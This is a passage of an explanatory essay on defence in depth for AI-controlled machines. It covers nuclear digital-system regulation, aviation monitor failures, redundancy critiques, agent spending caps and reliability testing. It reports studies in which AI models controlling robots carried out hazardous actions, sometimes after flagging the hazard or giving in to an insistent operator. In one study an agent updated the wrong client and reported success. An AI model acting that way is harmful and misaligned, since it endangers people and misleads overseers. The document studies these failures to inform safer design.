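3. The applicant must show that each failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it adds no significant risk. If the risk is significant and other measures are not shown to be adequate, there must be a diverse means. This can be an ordinary plant system of sufficient quality, or an operator with enough time to act.
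4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and the defect must be unlikely to affect them. An applicant may propose something else if the plant's design is equally safe.

The main change is that the third point no longer automatically requires a diverse means when a failure could disable a safety function. The applicant can instead show that the risk is small or that other protection is good enough. The last sentence of the fourth point is also new. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, wanted to use risk assessments to relax the control-room requirement. The staff refused because operators might otherwise have no way to act when the digital system failed. The commissioners kept the requirement but added the alternative.

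The 2024 guidance turns the policy into a review procedure. Systems that matter most to safety, such as the one that shuts down the reactor, need a detailed assessment. A chiller that cools the control room gets a less strict review, since operators have other ways to deal with a warm room. But connecting a minor system to an important one brings the minor system under the stricter review, because a fault may spread from one to the other through the connection.

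The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* answers NEI's objections to several parts of the draft. NEI argued that reviewers would push companies to assume a failure probability of 1, which could distort the results when added to other cautious assumptions, such as those about fires. The NRC replied that the data did not support a best estimate, although reviewers could accept a cautious value below 1 if the applicant justified it. NEI also wanted to restrict the guidance to safety systems such as reactor protection. The NRC refused because the commissioners' policy covers digital control systems more generally.

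The draft also called for independent confirmation that a company's hazard analysis was correct and complete if the company relied on something other than diversity. NEI objected that this was a higher standard than the usual "reasonable assurance" and argued that considering a sufficient range of hazards should be enough. The NRC revised the wording but maintained that less diversity requires more confidence in the design. It also kept its general position on control-room equipment but clarified when the same controls can satisfy both the third and fourth points.

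The NRC accepted NEI's suggestion of a watchdog as an example of protection that doesn't require a second full system. The watchdog must not depend on the software it checks, and it must put the actuators in a safe state when that software stops responding. Like any watchdog, it would still miss wrong outputs that arrive on time.

Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft would remove older wording that seemed to stop plant owners from upgrading reactor protection systems without prior approval. The NRC says this wording "gave a mistaken impression". Owners would still have to meet the existing conditions for making changes without approval, and the draft clarifies that their assessments should address common-cause failures in software. The change is not final, and the comment period runs until 20 December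 2026.

For the bench arm, the NRC's approach would mean assuming that the gate has a bug and asking what the monitor and the physical limits still prevent. This avoids estimating how often the layers fail together, but it has two weaknesses. First, an assessment covers only the failures that somebody thinks of, and G-VATL's designers had apparently not thought of a "healthy" computer that could not send commands. Second, deciding that a diverse means is unlikely to share the defect still takes judgement. The NRC has had a method for scoring diversity since 2010, but the 2024 guidance warns reviewers not to rely on it alone because nobody has benchmarked it.

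### A checklist for the bench arm

The arm's gate, monitor and physical limit look separate on a diagram, but they may still share quite a lot.

| What the layers may share | Layers at risk | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A software library that handles units or signs | Gate and monitor | With the gate bypassed, does the monitor stop the arm in both directions? |
| A wrong idea of a safe speed | Gate, monitor and physical limit | Does fitting a sharper or heavier tool trigger a new risk assessment? |
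| A wrong idea of where people stand | Gate and monitor | Can someone reach the arm from behind the bench, out of the camera's view and off the mat? |
| The AI's camera or vision software | Gate | Does the monitor still work with the camera covered? |
| An electricity supply | Gate, monitor and physical limit | What happens if the voltage is too low or too high, as well as when it fails? |
| A cabinet | Gate and monitor | Could heat or a spilled drink reach both processors? |
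| A technician, laptop or update | Gate and monitor | Can one person change both speed limits in one session? |
| A gearbox | Gate, monitor and physical limit | Do the brakes hold the joint itself, or only the motor? |

The physical limit depends on the power supply because a motor's top speed is roughly proportional to its voltage. If a technician replaced a 24-volt supply with a 48-volt one and the drive tolerated it, the arm's top speed could rise from 2 m/s to about 4 m/s, which would raise its maximum kinetic energy from 20 J to about 80 J. The same mistake might also damage the electronics of the gate and the monitor, so it could disable all three layers. A plug that fits only the correct supply would prevent this.

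If the brakes are on the motor's side of the gearbox, a broken gear could let a raised arm fall even with the motor stopped and the brakes closed. The gate's commands would no longer reach the joint, and the gears would no longer limit its speed. The monitor's sensor would detect the fall, but its brakes could not stop it. A brake on the joint itself would still work, and so would a counterweight.

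## How protective layers cause harm of their own

Defence in depth depends on added layers not creating dangers as large as the ones they remove, but sometimes they do. A brake on the bench arm's joint would hold the arm up if a gear broke, but it could also close by mistake and jolt a pan of hot oil out of the gripper. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* mentions a near-meltdown at the Fermi reactor in the United States, where an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant into the core.

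### A risk formula that counts false stops

The bound on undetected violations from Littlewood and Rushby leaves out the stops that a monitor triggers for no good reason. Their full formula for a monitored machine adds the two kinds of failure, each multiplied by its cost:

risk per hour ≤ *c*<sub>1</sub> × (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B1</sub>) + *c*<sub>2</sub> × (*M*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>B2</sub> × *P*<sub>B2</sub>).

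The first half covers missed violations, where *c*<sub>1</sub> is the loss from each one and the bracket is the earlier bound. In the second half, *c*<sub>2</sub> is the loss from a false stop, and *M*<sub>2</sub> is the rate of false stops due to anything the monitor shares with the rest of the machine, such as a sensor. *P*<sub>B2</sub> is the probability that the monitor has a design fault that could cause a false stop, and *F*<sub>B2</sub> is how often it would do so if it had one. The monitor needs a separate probability for each kind of failure because one that kept the arm permanently stopped, for example, would make false stops but never miss a violation.

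When violations are rarer, a monitor misses fewer of them, but it doesn't make fewer false stops, because a false stop can happen at any time. Suppose the bench arm's monitor checks the speed 100 times a second. With a working gate, the monitor has to act about once in 100,000 hours. In that time it makes 36 billion checks, and any of them could stop the arm needlessly.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a fault of this kind, and that the fault would stop the arm every 100 hours on average. The expected rate of false stops is then 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour. Violations get past the gate at a rate of about 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, and the monitor prevents nearly all of them. It therefore reduces the total risk only if a false stop is less than about a tenth as harmful as a missed violation. That is easily true if someone only has to press a reset button. But if engineers improved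 the gate so that a tenth as many violations got past it, the monitor would prevent a tenth as many and cause just as many false stops, so the limit would fall to about a hundredth.

Littlewood and Rushby think a modest claim about missed violations, such as *P*<sub>B1</sub> = 10<sup>−3</sup>, is enough to make a monitor useful. But if false stops are dangerous, *P*<sub>B2</sub> may have to be as low as 10<sup>−6</sup>. If tests produce no false stops, they could support an *F*<sub>B2</sub> of around 10<sup>−3</sup>, and a *P*<sub>B2</sub> of about 10<sup>−3</sup> might then be enough.

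### Qantas Flight 72

The flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 keep the aircraft within set limits, much as a gate does. If the angle between the wings and the oncoming air gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the computers push the nose down before that happens. On 7 October 2008, they pushed the nose down on a Qantas A330 that was cruising normally at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth.

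According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian accident report, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. Almost everyone who was not strapped in was thrown against the ceiling by the movement. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

The aircraft had three units that measured the angle, and one of them had begun to send out false spikes. The computers had a filter against such spikes, which failed as follows:

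1. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. They also compared all three readings, and a spike from unit 1 disagreed with the other two.
2. They therefore ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next readings without comparing them. Unit 1 was producing another spike at that moment, of 50.6 degrees. Averaged with the correct 2.3 degrees from unit 2, it gave about 26 degrees.
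4. Two protective functions responded to the apparent stall. One moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees and the other by 6, and the computers added the two together.

For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft dropped 650 feet. Less than three minutes later, the computers pitched it down again, less severely.

The two channels in each computer checked each other and ran software written by separate teams, but they did not catch the flaw because both teams had worked from the same specification. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had also failed to reveal it. The rule that let the spike through was part of a precaution against a different error. The ATSB explains that the designers used an average because two of the three sensors sat close together on the right side of the nose. When the aircraft flew slightly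 sideways, those two could agree on a wrong value and outvote the correct one.

The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Protection against stalls may well justify one accident of this kind. Airbus has since redesigned the filter so that, according to the ATSB, bad data from any single unit cannot affect it.

### American Airlines Flight 903

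A monitor can also do harm while working as specified. On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami slowed too much as it levelled off at 16,000 feet. It stalled, rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously injured. During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two or three seconds when, in the first officer's words, "the situation was at its gravest".

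NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigators, explains why the pilots of Flight 903 lost their displays. The computers that drew the displays were designed to reset and run a self-test if the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, because such a rapid change could mean that the data was wrong. On Flight 903 the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Until the displays came back, the pilots had only the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

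The NTSB's final finding was that the crew caused the upset by letting the airspeed fall and not using the proper technique to recover from the stall, but the monitor made the situation worse. An aircraft is most likely to roll at 40 degrees per second when it is out of control, which is also when its pilots most need their instruments. A value of *c*<sub>2</sub> based on losing the displays for three seconds in level flight is therefore far too low for the situations in which this monitor was likely to act.

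Littlewood and Rushby note that even a perfect monitor would have done the same, since "perfect" only means that it detects the condition its designers chose. A fast roll was a poor sign of faulty data. They doubt that a monitor with so little information could have done much better. They suggest other protection, such as checksums, which are extra digits sent with the data so the receiver can tell whether the data changed on the way.

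### How people respond to protection

False stops also change how people behave. If the bench arm's monitor has the fault described above, it stops the arm needlessly once every 100 hours, while a real violation reaches it only once every 100,000 hours. Workers would see about 1,000 false stops for every real one and would soon learn to press reset without looking. The operator at Tyler did much the same when the Therac-25 paused.

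Workers might also switch the monitor off. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, calls this the "dedicated worker" problem. Workers have to get the job done on time every day, while an accident is only a remote possibility, so the most committed workers are the ones who defeat measures that get in their way. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. Norman gives everyday examples instead of figures, so the paper doesn't show how often workers bypass interlocks on machines.

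Even occasional bypassing can make a monitor fail much more often. Suppose the monitor fails on 1% of demands when it is on, and workers switch it off for two hours in a 40-hour week. If demands are equally likely at any time, it fails on about 6% of them overall. The real figure could be higher, because people are most likely to switch off a monitor during awkward jobs that keep triggering it, and those jobs may also be the dangerous ones. Designers can make a similar choice in advance, as they probably did with the rule that suppressed the A340's low-fuel warning.

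A layer can also deteriorate unnoticed, as when a brake seizes between tests, and a unit that has already misbehaved may stay in service. The unit that produced the Qantas spikes had behaved similarly on the same aircraft in September 2006, without causing an upset, and was still in the same position two years later. The airline's maintenance database recorded a unit's serial number only if someone removed the unit for examination, which made repeated faults harder to trace. Removing this unit might not have helped, however, because extensive tests after the accident found nothing wrong with it.

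People may also be less careful with one layer because they trust another. The crew of Flight 903 believed that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was holding their speed at 210 knots. But it had disengaged during the descent, and the aircraft slowed to about 170 knots before they pushed the throttles forward. The NTSB was concerned that the crew had let the speed fall because of this belief.

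The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a more disputed case. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, with the second as a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold could slow the first ring's movement into place. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold impaired both rings, and the shuttle exploded.

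The political scientist Scott Sagan sees this as overconfidence in a backup. Others blame pressure to launch on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's rules had come to allow risky operations unless someone could prove them extremely unsafe, and the engineers lacked the data to prove it. Sagan replies that this does not explain why nobody demanded more time. These explanations are compatible, so the case supports Sagan's view but does not settle the matter.

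### Sagan's critique and the replies

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned against simply adding guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, and described three general ways in which redundancy can backfire. An extra component can introduce a fault that disables all the others. People who know that others are checking may check less carefully. And people may take more risks because of the added safety.

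He illustrated the first with aircraft engines. More engines make it less likely that all will stop, but each one might also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. In an extract that Farnam Street reproduces, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures disable every other engine too. If each engine fails with a small probability *p*, and any one engine can keep the aircraft flying, the chance of losing all power is roughly

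- *p* with one engine
- 0.8*p* with two engines
- 1.2*p* with three engines.

Two engines are therefore better than one, but three are worse than either. Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

The result depends on the assumption that 40% of failures disable the other engines. If only 1% did, three engines would be far safer than one. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) raises the same objection to Sagan's model of guards who leave the work to others. In that model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead has each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Six guards then have about a 91% chance of stopping an attack, if one effective guard is enough.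 No public data showed which model was closer to the truth, so Bunn recommended testing this in exercises with mock attackers.

Other replies were more dismissive. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy in Sagan's sense to have little relevance to nuclear security, and Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, objected that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found partial support for Sagan. Faults that disable the whole force, such as guards who secretly work for the attackers, made security worse as the force grew, and shirking aggravated the effect. According to an earlier version of the article, extra risk-taking did not make the system backfire, but it left less margin for other failures. Because the model was built mostly on Sagan's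 hypotheses, its results show that they are consistent but are little evidence of how strong these effects are in practice.

Lala and Harper, in *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (1994), recall that in the 1970s it was "all too easy" to build a redundant computer that failed more often than a single one. Designers had often overlooked how errors spread between the copies and how to keep the copies synchronized. By contrast, each Apollo spacecraft relied on one simple guidance computer, and NASA recorded no permanent failure in over 100,000 hours of operation. But Lala and Harper also report that engineers later found rigorous ways to handle independent hardware faults, so the early failures count more against careless redundancy than against redundancy itself.

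Sagan's point that backups encourage shirking may apply to a learning controller, though not to a brake, which works the same whether or not there is a second one. If the gate reduces every excessive speed and the controller is not penalized for requesting one, training gives it no incentive to propose safe speeds. The gate would then have to correct more excessive requests than it did when engineers tested it.

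### Designing layers that do less harm

The simplest response is to keep each added layer small and give it as little influence as possible over the parts that already work. The space shuttle had four main flight computers and a fifth, the backup, with separately written software. Lala and Harper report that the main constraint on the backup was that it not make the primary system less reliable. The crew had to switch to it by hand, so it could not take over by mistake.

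Designers can also make a false stop less harmful. On the A340, a monitor's warning about badly distributed fuel would only have sent the pilots to a checklist, so Littlewood and Rushby would accept a fairly modest claim about how rarely the monitor gives false alarms. On the bench arm, the monitor could respond to a doubtful reading by slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s, and cut the power only if the arm failed to slow down. The commands for slowing down need a path around the gate, as do those for lowering a hot pan.

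The threshold for a stop should depend on the cost of each error. If a reading means that there is real danger with probability *r*, ignoring it costs *r* × *c*<sub>1</sub> on average, and stopping costs (1 − *r*) × *c*<sub>2</sub>. Stopping is the better choice when

*r* > *c*<sub>2</sub>/(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>).

If a false stop does a thousandth as much harm as a missed violation, the arm should stop whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1%. If the arm is carrying hot oil and a false stop does half as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold rises to one in three. The ratio of these harms, *r*, is hard to estimate. The F-16's four flight computers were only loosely synchronised, so their outputs never matched exactly. According to Lala and Harper, engineers had considerable trouble deciding how large a difference should count as a fault.

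Waiting for a second reading reduces false stops but delays necessary ones. Below 500 feet, where an unnecessary dive is most dangerous, the A330's stall protection acted only if the angle of attack stayed too high for two seconds. The computers rejected a unit whose readings were wrong for more than one second, so spikes like those on Flight 72 could not have triggered this protection near the ground. The bench arm has much less time. If its monitor waited another 20 ms for confirmation, the arm could reach 0.70 m/s instead of 0.60 m/s before the brakes took effect, and its kinetic energy could reach 2.5 J instead of 1.8 J.

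The system should alert someone whenever a protective layer intervenes or stops working. The A330's computers could reject a unit for the rest of a flight without triggering a warning to the crew. The A300 showed that the autothrottle had disengaged by displaying a steady amber label and turning off three green lights. The NTSB compared this with the Boeing 757, 767 and 777, which sound an alert until a pilot presses a button to confirm manual control. The agency recommended that the US regulator consider requiring stronger warnings on the A300.

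Alarms can become a nuisance when there are too many. The Qantas crew received a stream of warnings and cautions, most of them spurious, while they were trying to work out what was wrong. On the bench arm, a corrected command every 100 hours is rare enough to justify an immediate alert. A gate that corrects commands every few seconds should record each correction, send an engineer the total, and sound the alarm only for faults that someone at the bench has to deal with.

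## The risk that no combination of these layers removes

The machine can hurt someone even when every protective layer works as designed. It may do something harmful that its rules permit, or meet a danger that its designers never considered. If an AI controls payments or messages instead of motors, there may be no physical limit behind the gate. Even where the layers cover a hazard, testing may not be able to show that they fail rarely enough.

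### Harm from permitted actions

Suppose a parent asks a kitchen robot to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is in a child's toy box. The robot lowers the knife into the box slowly and gently. The speed passes the gate's check, the monitor measures a normal movement, and the arm stays far below its physical limits. The injury happens later, when the child reaches into the box.

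*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) uses the term *semantic safety* for common-sense constraints like this one. These constraints are hard to work out from geometry alone, and the harm may come long after the robot breaks them. If the arm finished moving an hour earlier, a monitor that can brake it in 60 ms cannot prevent the harm.

In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six AI models on the toy-box task and ten other tasks that combine an innocent request with a hazard in the scene. In one, the robot is holding a flammable aerosol can over a hob it has just switched on when someone tells it to put the can down in front of itself. The models chose the harmful action in 14% of runs when they only had to describe in a chat what a robot should do, and carried it out in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. Both figures include runs in which the model first refused but gave in when the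 operator insisted.

Only the three models with downloadable weights became less safe. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% in chat to 80% on the arm. The two OpenAI models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. Choosing a better controller therefore greatly reduces this risk, but a good result in chat is not enough to identify one.

In 55% of the unsafe runs in which a model controlled the robot step by step, the model flagged the hazard and then went ahead anyway. A gate could stop the arm whenever the model raises such a warning, but in 32% of these runs the model did not mention the hazard at all.

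The harm can also depend on what the arm is holding. In *RoboSafe* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled a small real arm in two tests, one asking it to pick up a knife and swing it, and the other to drop a wooden cube from a height onto a platform where someone might be lying. The same movements with a sponge would be harmless. An added check that considered the context stopped the arm both times, but two tests are too few to show how often such a check would work.

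Harmless steps can also combine into a harmful result, as MCAS's repeated nose-down movements did. In another of Alt's tasks, someone asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which give off toxic chlorine gas when mixed. Pouring either one into an empty beaker is fine, so a gate that checks one pour at a time would need a record of what is already in the beaker to catch the danger. The models took the unsafe action in 19 of 60 runs on the simulated arm.

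This kind of memory has to last from one task to the next. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and has to stop halfway through rinsing it. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. They argue that the robot should treat the cloth as dirty until it has evidence that the cloth is clean, and that a task record marked "cleaned" is not enough.

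### Hazards on nobody's list

In another of Tsai and colleagues' examples, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, so every clearance check passes, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table. The designers could have added a rule for cords if they had thought of them. Otherwise, every layer would allow the movement every time. Each layer's probability of failure for this hazard would then be 1, and multiplying the probabilities for ten layers would still give 1.

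Kim and colleagues explain that longer lists do not solve the problem because a robot in an open-ended setting meets too many combinations of objects, people and tasks to list. Training a safety check on real data has a similar weakness, because such data rarely include catastrophic failures.

An AI that judges each plan by common sense might recognise a hazard that nobody wrote down. Such an AI is probably the most promising addition to fixed rules, but it can misjudge a scene. Tsai and colleagues discuss CORE, a system that works out safety rules from a robot's camera images and then enforces them. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

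Physical limits have an advantage here because they work without a list of foreseen hazards. A motor that cannot move the arm faster than 0.5 m/s limits the energy of any blow from the arm, including one that nobody foresaw. But it does not limit energy from other sources. A 1 kg pitcher that falls from a 75 cm table hits the floor with about 7 J, even if the arm that pulled it off was moving at 0.25 m/s and had only 0.31 J of kinetic energy.

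Designers can also narrow the robot's task. An arm that only passes screwdrivers across a fixed bench will encounter few lamp cords, but a household robot cannot avoid them. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a robot should look from another angle, or ask the user, if it cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle. This helps only if the robot already treats the cord as potentially relevant.

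### Payments, deletions and messages

An AI agent that works on a computer has no gear ratio or fuse to limit what it does. Paying out $1 million takes no more effort than paying out $10. If the agent's gate passes everything, the only physical limits on the damage may be the money in the account or the number of files on the disk.

A post on EngX, the online community of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, points out that automation repeats its mistakes. A wrong decision about one support ticket is minor, but applied to 5,000 tickets it is a serious incident. The post recommends limiting what the AI can access, how much it can change at once and how fast it can act. It also recommends a safe mode in which the AI can still draft and summarise but not send or update anything.

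The table gives examples of the nearest substitutes for physical limits and how each could fail.

| Substitute | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can draft emails but not send them | An administrator gives it a role that includes sending |
| Cap on size | No refund above $500 | Someone enters the cap as 50,000, thinking that the field is in cents |
| Cap on rate | No more than 20 refunds a day | The counter returns to zero whenever the program restarts |
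| Delay | Payments wait 24 hours | Nobody looks at the waiting payments |
| Reversibility | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | The agent can also empty the recovery folder |

Together, these controls can limit the total loss:

largest loss = largest amount per action × actions per day × days until someone stops the agent.

With the caps in the table and three days to notice a problem, the limit is $500 × 20 × 3 = $30,000. Without a cap on the rate, the formula gives no useful limit.

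In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker recommends putting the controls outside the agent, in a gateway that all its actions must pass through. He works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a gateway. His sample policy allows a refund agent to issue refunds below 500. If the amounts are in dollars, 1,000 refunds of $499 would satisfy that rule and cost $499,000. Brooker also describes a stricter policy that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. That would prevent the repeated refunds, as long as the software tracks orders correctly.

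All the controls in the table are software, so they can have the same kinds of bugs as the bench arm's gate. The same is true of recovery tools, such as the "rewind module" that *AgentRewind* (2026) adds to make an agent's work recoverable, and these tools also cannot make someone forget an email they have read.

A few substitutes come closer to a physical limit. No command can erase an unplugged backup disk. A prepaid account holding $2,000 limits the total an agent can spend, much as a 5 ml syringe limits how much a pump can inject. The bank enforces that limit with software, but because the bank is a separate organisation, its software is less likely to share a bug with the agent's gate.

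### An experiment with the safety layers switched off

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested controls like these in business software for managing clients. GPT-4o-mini turned users' requests into actions, which passed through three safety layers:

- a permission filter that hid any action the user had no right to take
- a validation step that rejected incomplete or badly formed data
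- a confirmation step that held certain jobs until the user approved them.

They ran 25 scenarios on a test copy of the system, once with all three layers on and once with all three off. The business software's own checks stayed on throughout.

| | Three layers on | Three layers off |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with the right outcome | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Scenarios that needed further human action | 8 | 0 |
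| Time per routine action | About 6 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

With the layers off, the business software still blocked three actions that the user had no right to take and three that reached into another workspace. It let through two changes to the wrong client's records. In both cases, the user had permission and the data was in the right form. One request was to update John's phone number, but there were three clients named John. The model chose one and reported success. With the layers on, the system listed all three and asked which one the user meant.

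The layers also made the system more useful. When data was missing, the validation step listed the fields the model needed to ask for, while the business software returned only a general error. But the layers could be wrong. A mistake in the rules for updating clients caused five false stops in a row before the developers corrected it.

The experiment does not show how much each layer contributed, because Sohail and Haider switched all three off together. They list a hypothesis about disabling individual layers as confirmed, but leave tests that switch off one layer at a time to future work. They also ran each scenario only once per condition, with one small model and one application, and took the timings for their manual comparison from industry figures.

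Two unsafe changes with the layers off and none with them on are weak evidence in any case. If the layers made no difference, and each unsafe change was equally likely to occur with them on or off, both would occur with the layers off one time in four.

Sohail and Haider argue that more trials of checks enforced by code would add nothing, because the code gives the same result every time. That is true when the request is identical, but a bug such as the bench arm's sign error shows up only when the request changes.

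### Failures too rare to measure

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt. Suppose a layer fails on each demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent. The chance that it handles *n* demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

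After *n* demands without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. For Sohail and Haider's 25 scenarios without an unsafe change, the exact limit is 11%. That figure assumes the scenarios were a random sample of real requests, but many were deliberately difficult.

A layer has to handle about 30,000 demands without a failure to support a claim of 10<sup>−4</sup>. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) often wants 99% confidence, which takes about 46,000 demands, according to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), its guide for inspectors. At one test a minute, that takes 32 days. The tests must resemble real demands, and each must start with the system in the same state. ONR applies this method only to systems that act on demand, so it suits the bench arm's monitor better than software that steers the arm continuously.

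Some aircraft equipment must meet a much stricter requirement of less than 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour. By the same rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined three ways around the problem, using a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour flights.

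1. **Test more copies.** A system that just meets the requirement fails about once in 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years. With ten copies running at once, the expected wait for a single failure is still 114,000 years.
2. **Predict the improvement from repairs.** As engineers find and fix bugs, the failure rate falls, and they can extend the trend to estimate future reliability. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.
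3. **Combine separately written programs.** If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and do so independently, two of them should fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But suppose they really fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would claim a rate more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so they do not qualify.

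Simulated tests run much faster on today's computers than they did in 1993. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that marks the answers. If the marking program had the same sign error as the bench arm's gate, a billion passed tests would not reveal the error.

Some systems may still be very reliable. Littlewood and Rushby noted in 2012 that Airbus flight-control systems with separately designed software had flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure. But that evidence came from years of carrying passengers, so regulators did not have it when they decided whether to approve the systems.

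### The limits that British assessors set

For any single computer-based safety system, ONR allows a company to claim a failure probability no lower than 10<sup>−4</sup> per demand, although it accepts that future methods might justify a lower figure. By default, the company should claim a failure probability of about 0.3, which credits the system with working on 70% of demands. To claim a lower probability, the company has to show that it developed the system to a high standard and that independent experts have examined it thoroughly.

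ONR's inspectors are also wary of safety claims that combine many weak layers. If four software filters each fail on 30% of demands, multiplying those rates gives a combined failure rate of 0.8%. ONR would normally accept a claim of no better than about 10% for such a combination, because the filters may share faults that are hard to find. When a plant needs several different systems for its most important safety functions and one of them uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

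Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly limit the claim for any system to around 10<sup>−4</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup>. They interpret these limits as an acknowledgement that assessors will always have some doubt about whether the overall safety requirements are right. Even a billion successful speed tests would not show whether the requirements covered the toy box.

Littlewood and Strigini, who are often credited with a universal limit of this kind, say that they never proposed one and that applying the same limit to every system "would be absurd". How much an engineer can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. A protection system with a few lines of code is much easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

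Littlewood and Strigini defend putting probabilities on design faults. Some engineers object that the numbers encourage self-deception, but Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone gives it a number. They also disagree with others who conclude that, because nobody can demonstrate 10<sup>−9</sup>, aviation is right to certify software by the quality of its development. They argue that there is little hard evidence of how much good practice improves reliability. For example, they note that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

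### What a safety case can then claim

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the bench arm's makers fit a drivetrain that cannot exceed 0.5 m/s, test the brakes daily and put the monitor through 46,000 realistic tests without a failure. Their safety case could include these claims:

- The motors cannot drive the arm faster than 0.5 m/s, whatever the gate does.
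- With 99% confidence, the monitor misses fewer than one in 10,000 fast movements near people, provided that real movements resemble the tested ones.
- If the gate passes everything and the AI proposes an unsafe movement every 100 hours, fewer than one per million hours should get past the monitor.
- The case covers blunt tools on this bench. It does not cover knives, hot liquids or use in a home.

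The third claim allows up to 10<sup>−6</sup> missed violations per hour. For 1,000 arms, that could mean one about every six weeks. The makers could calculate a rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> by adding a working gate that misses one unsafe movement in 1,000, but only if the gate and the monitor fail independently. If they allow a probability of 10<sup>−5</sup> per demand for common-cause failures, as Littlewood and Rushby suggest, those failures alone contribute 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, 100 times the aviation figure.

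When the evidence falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three options. The company can deploy the system with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, the company can choose not to deploy it, or regulators can set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard relaxing a requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and they would rather people made it openly than stretched the technical evidence to avoid it.
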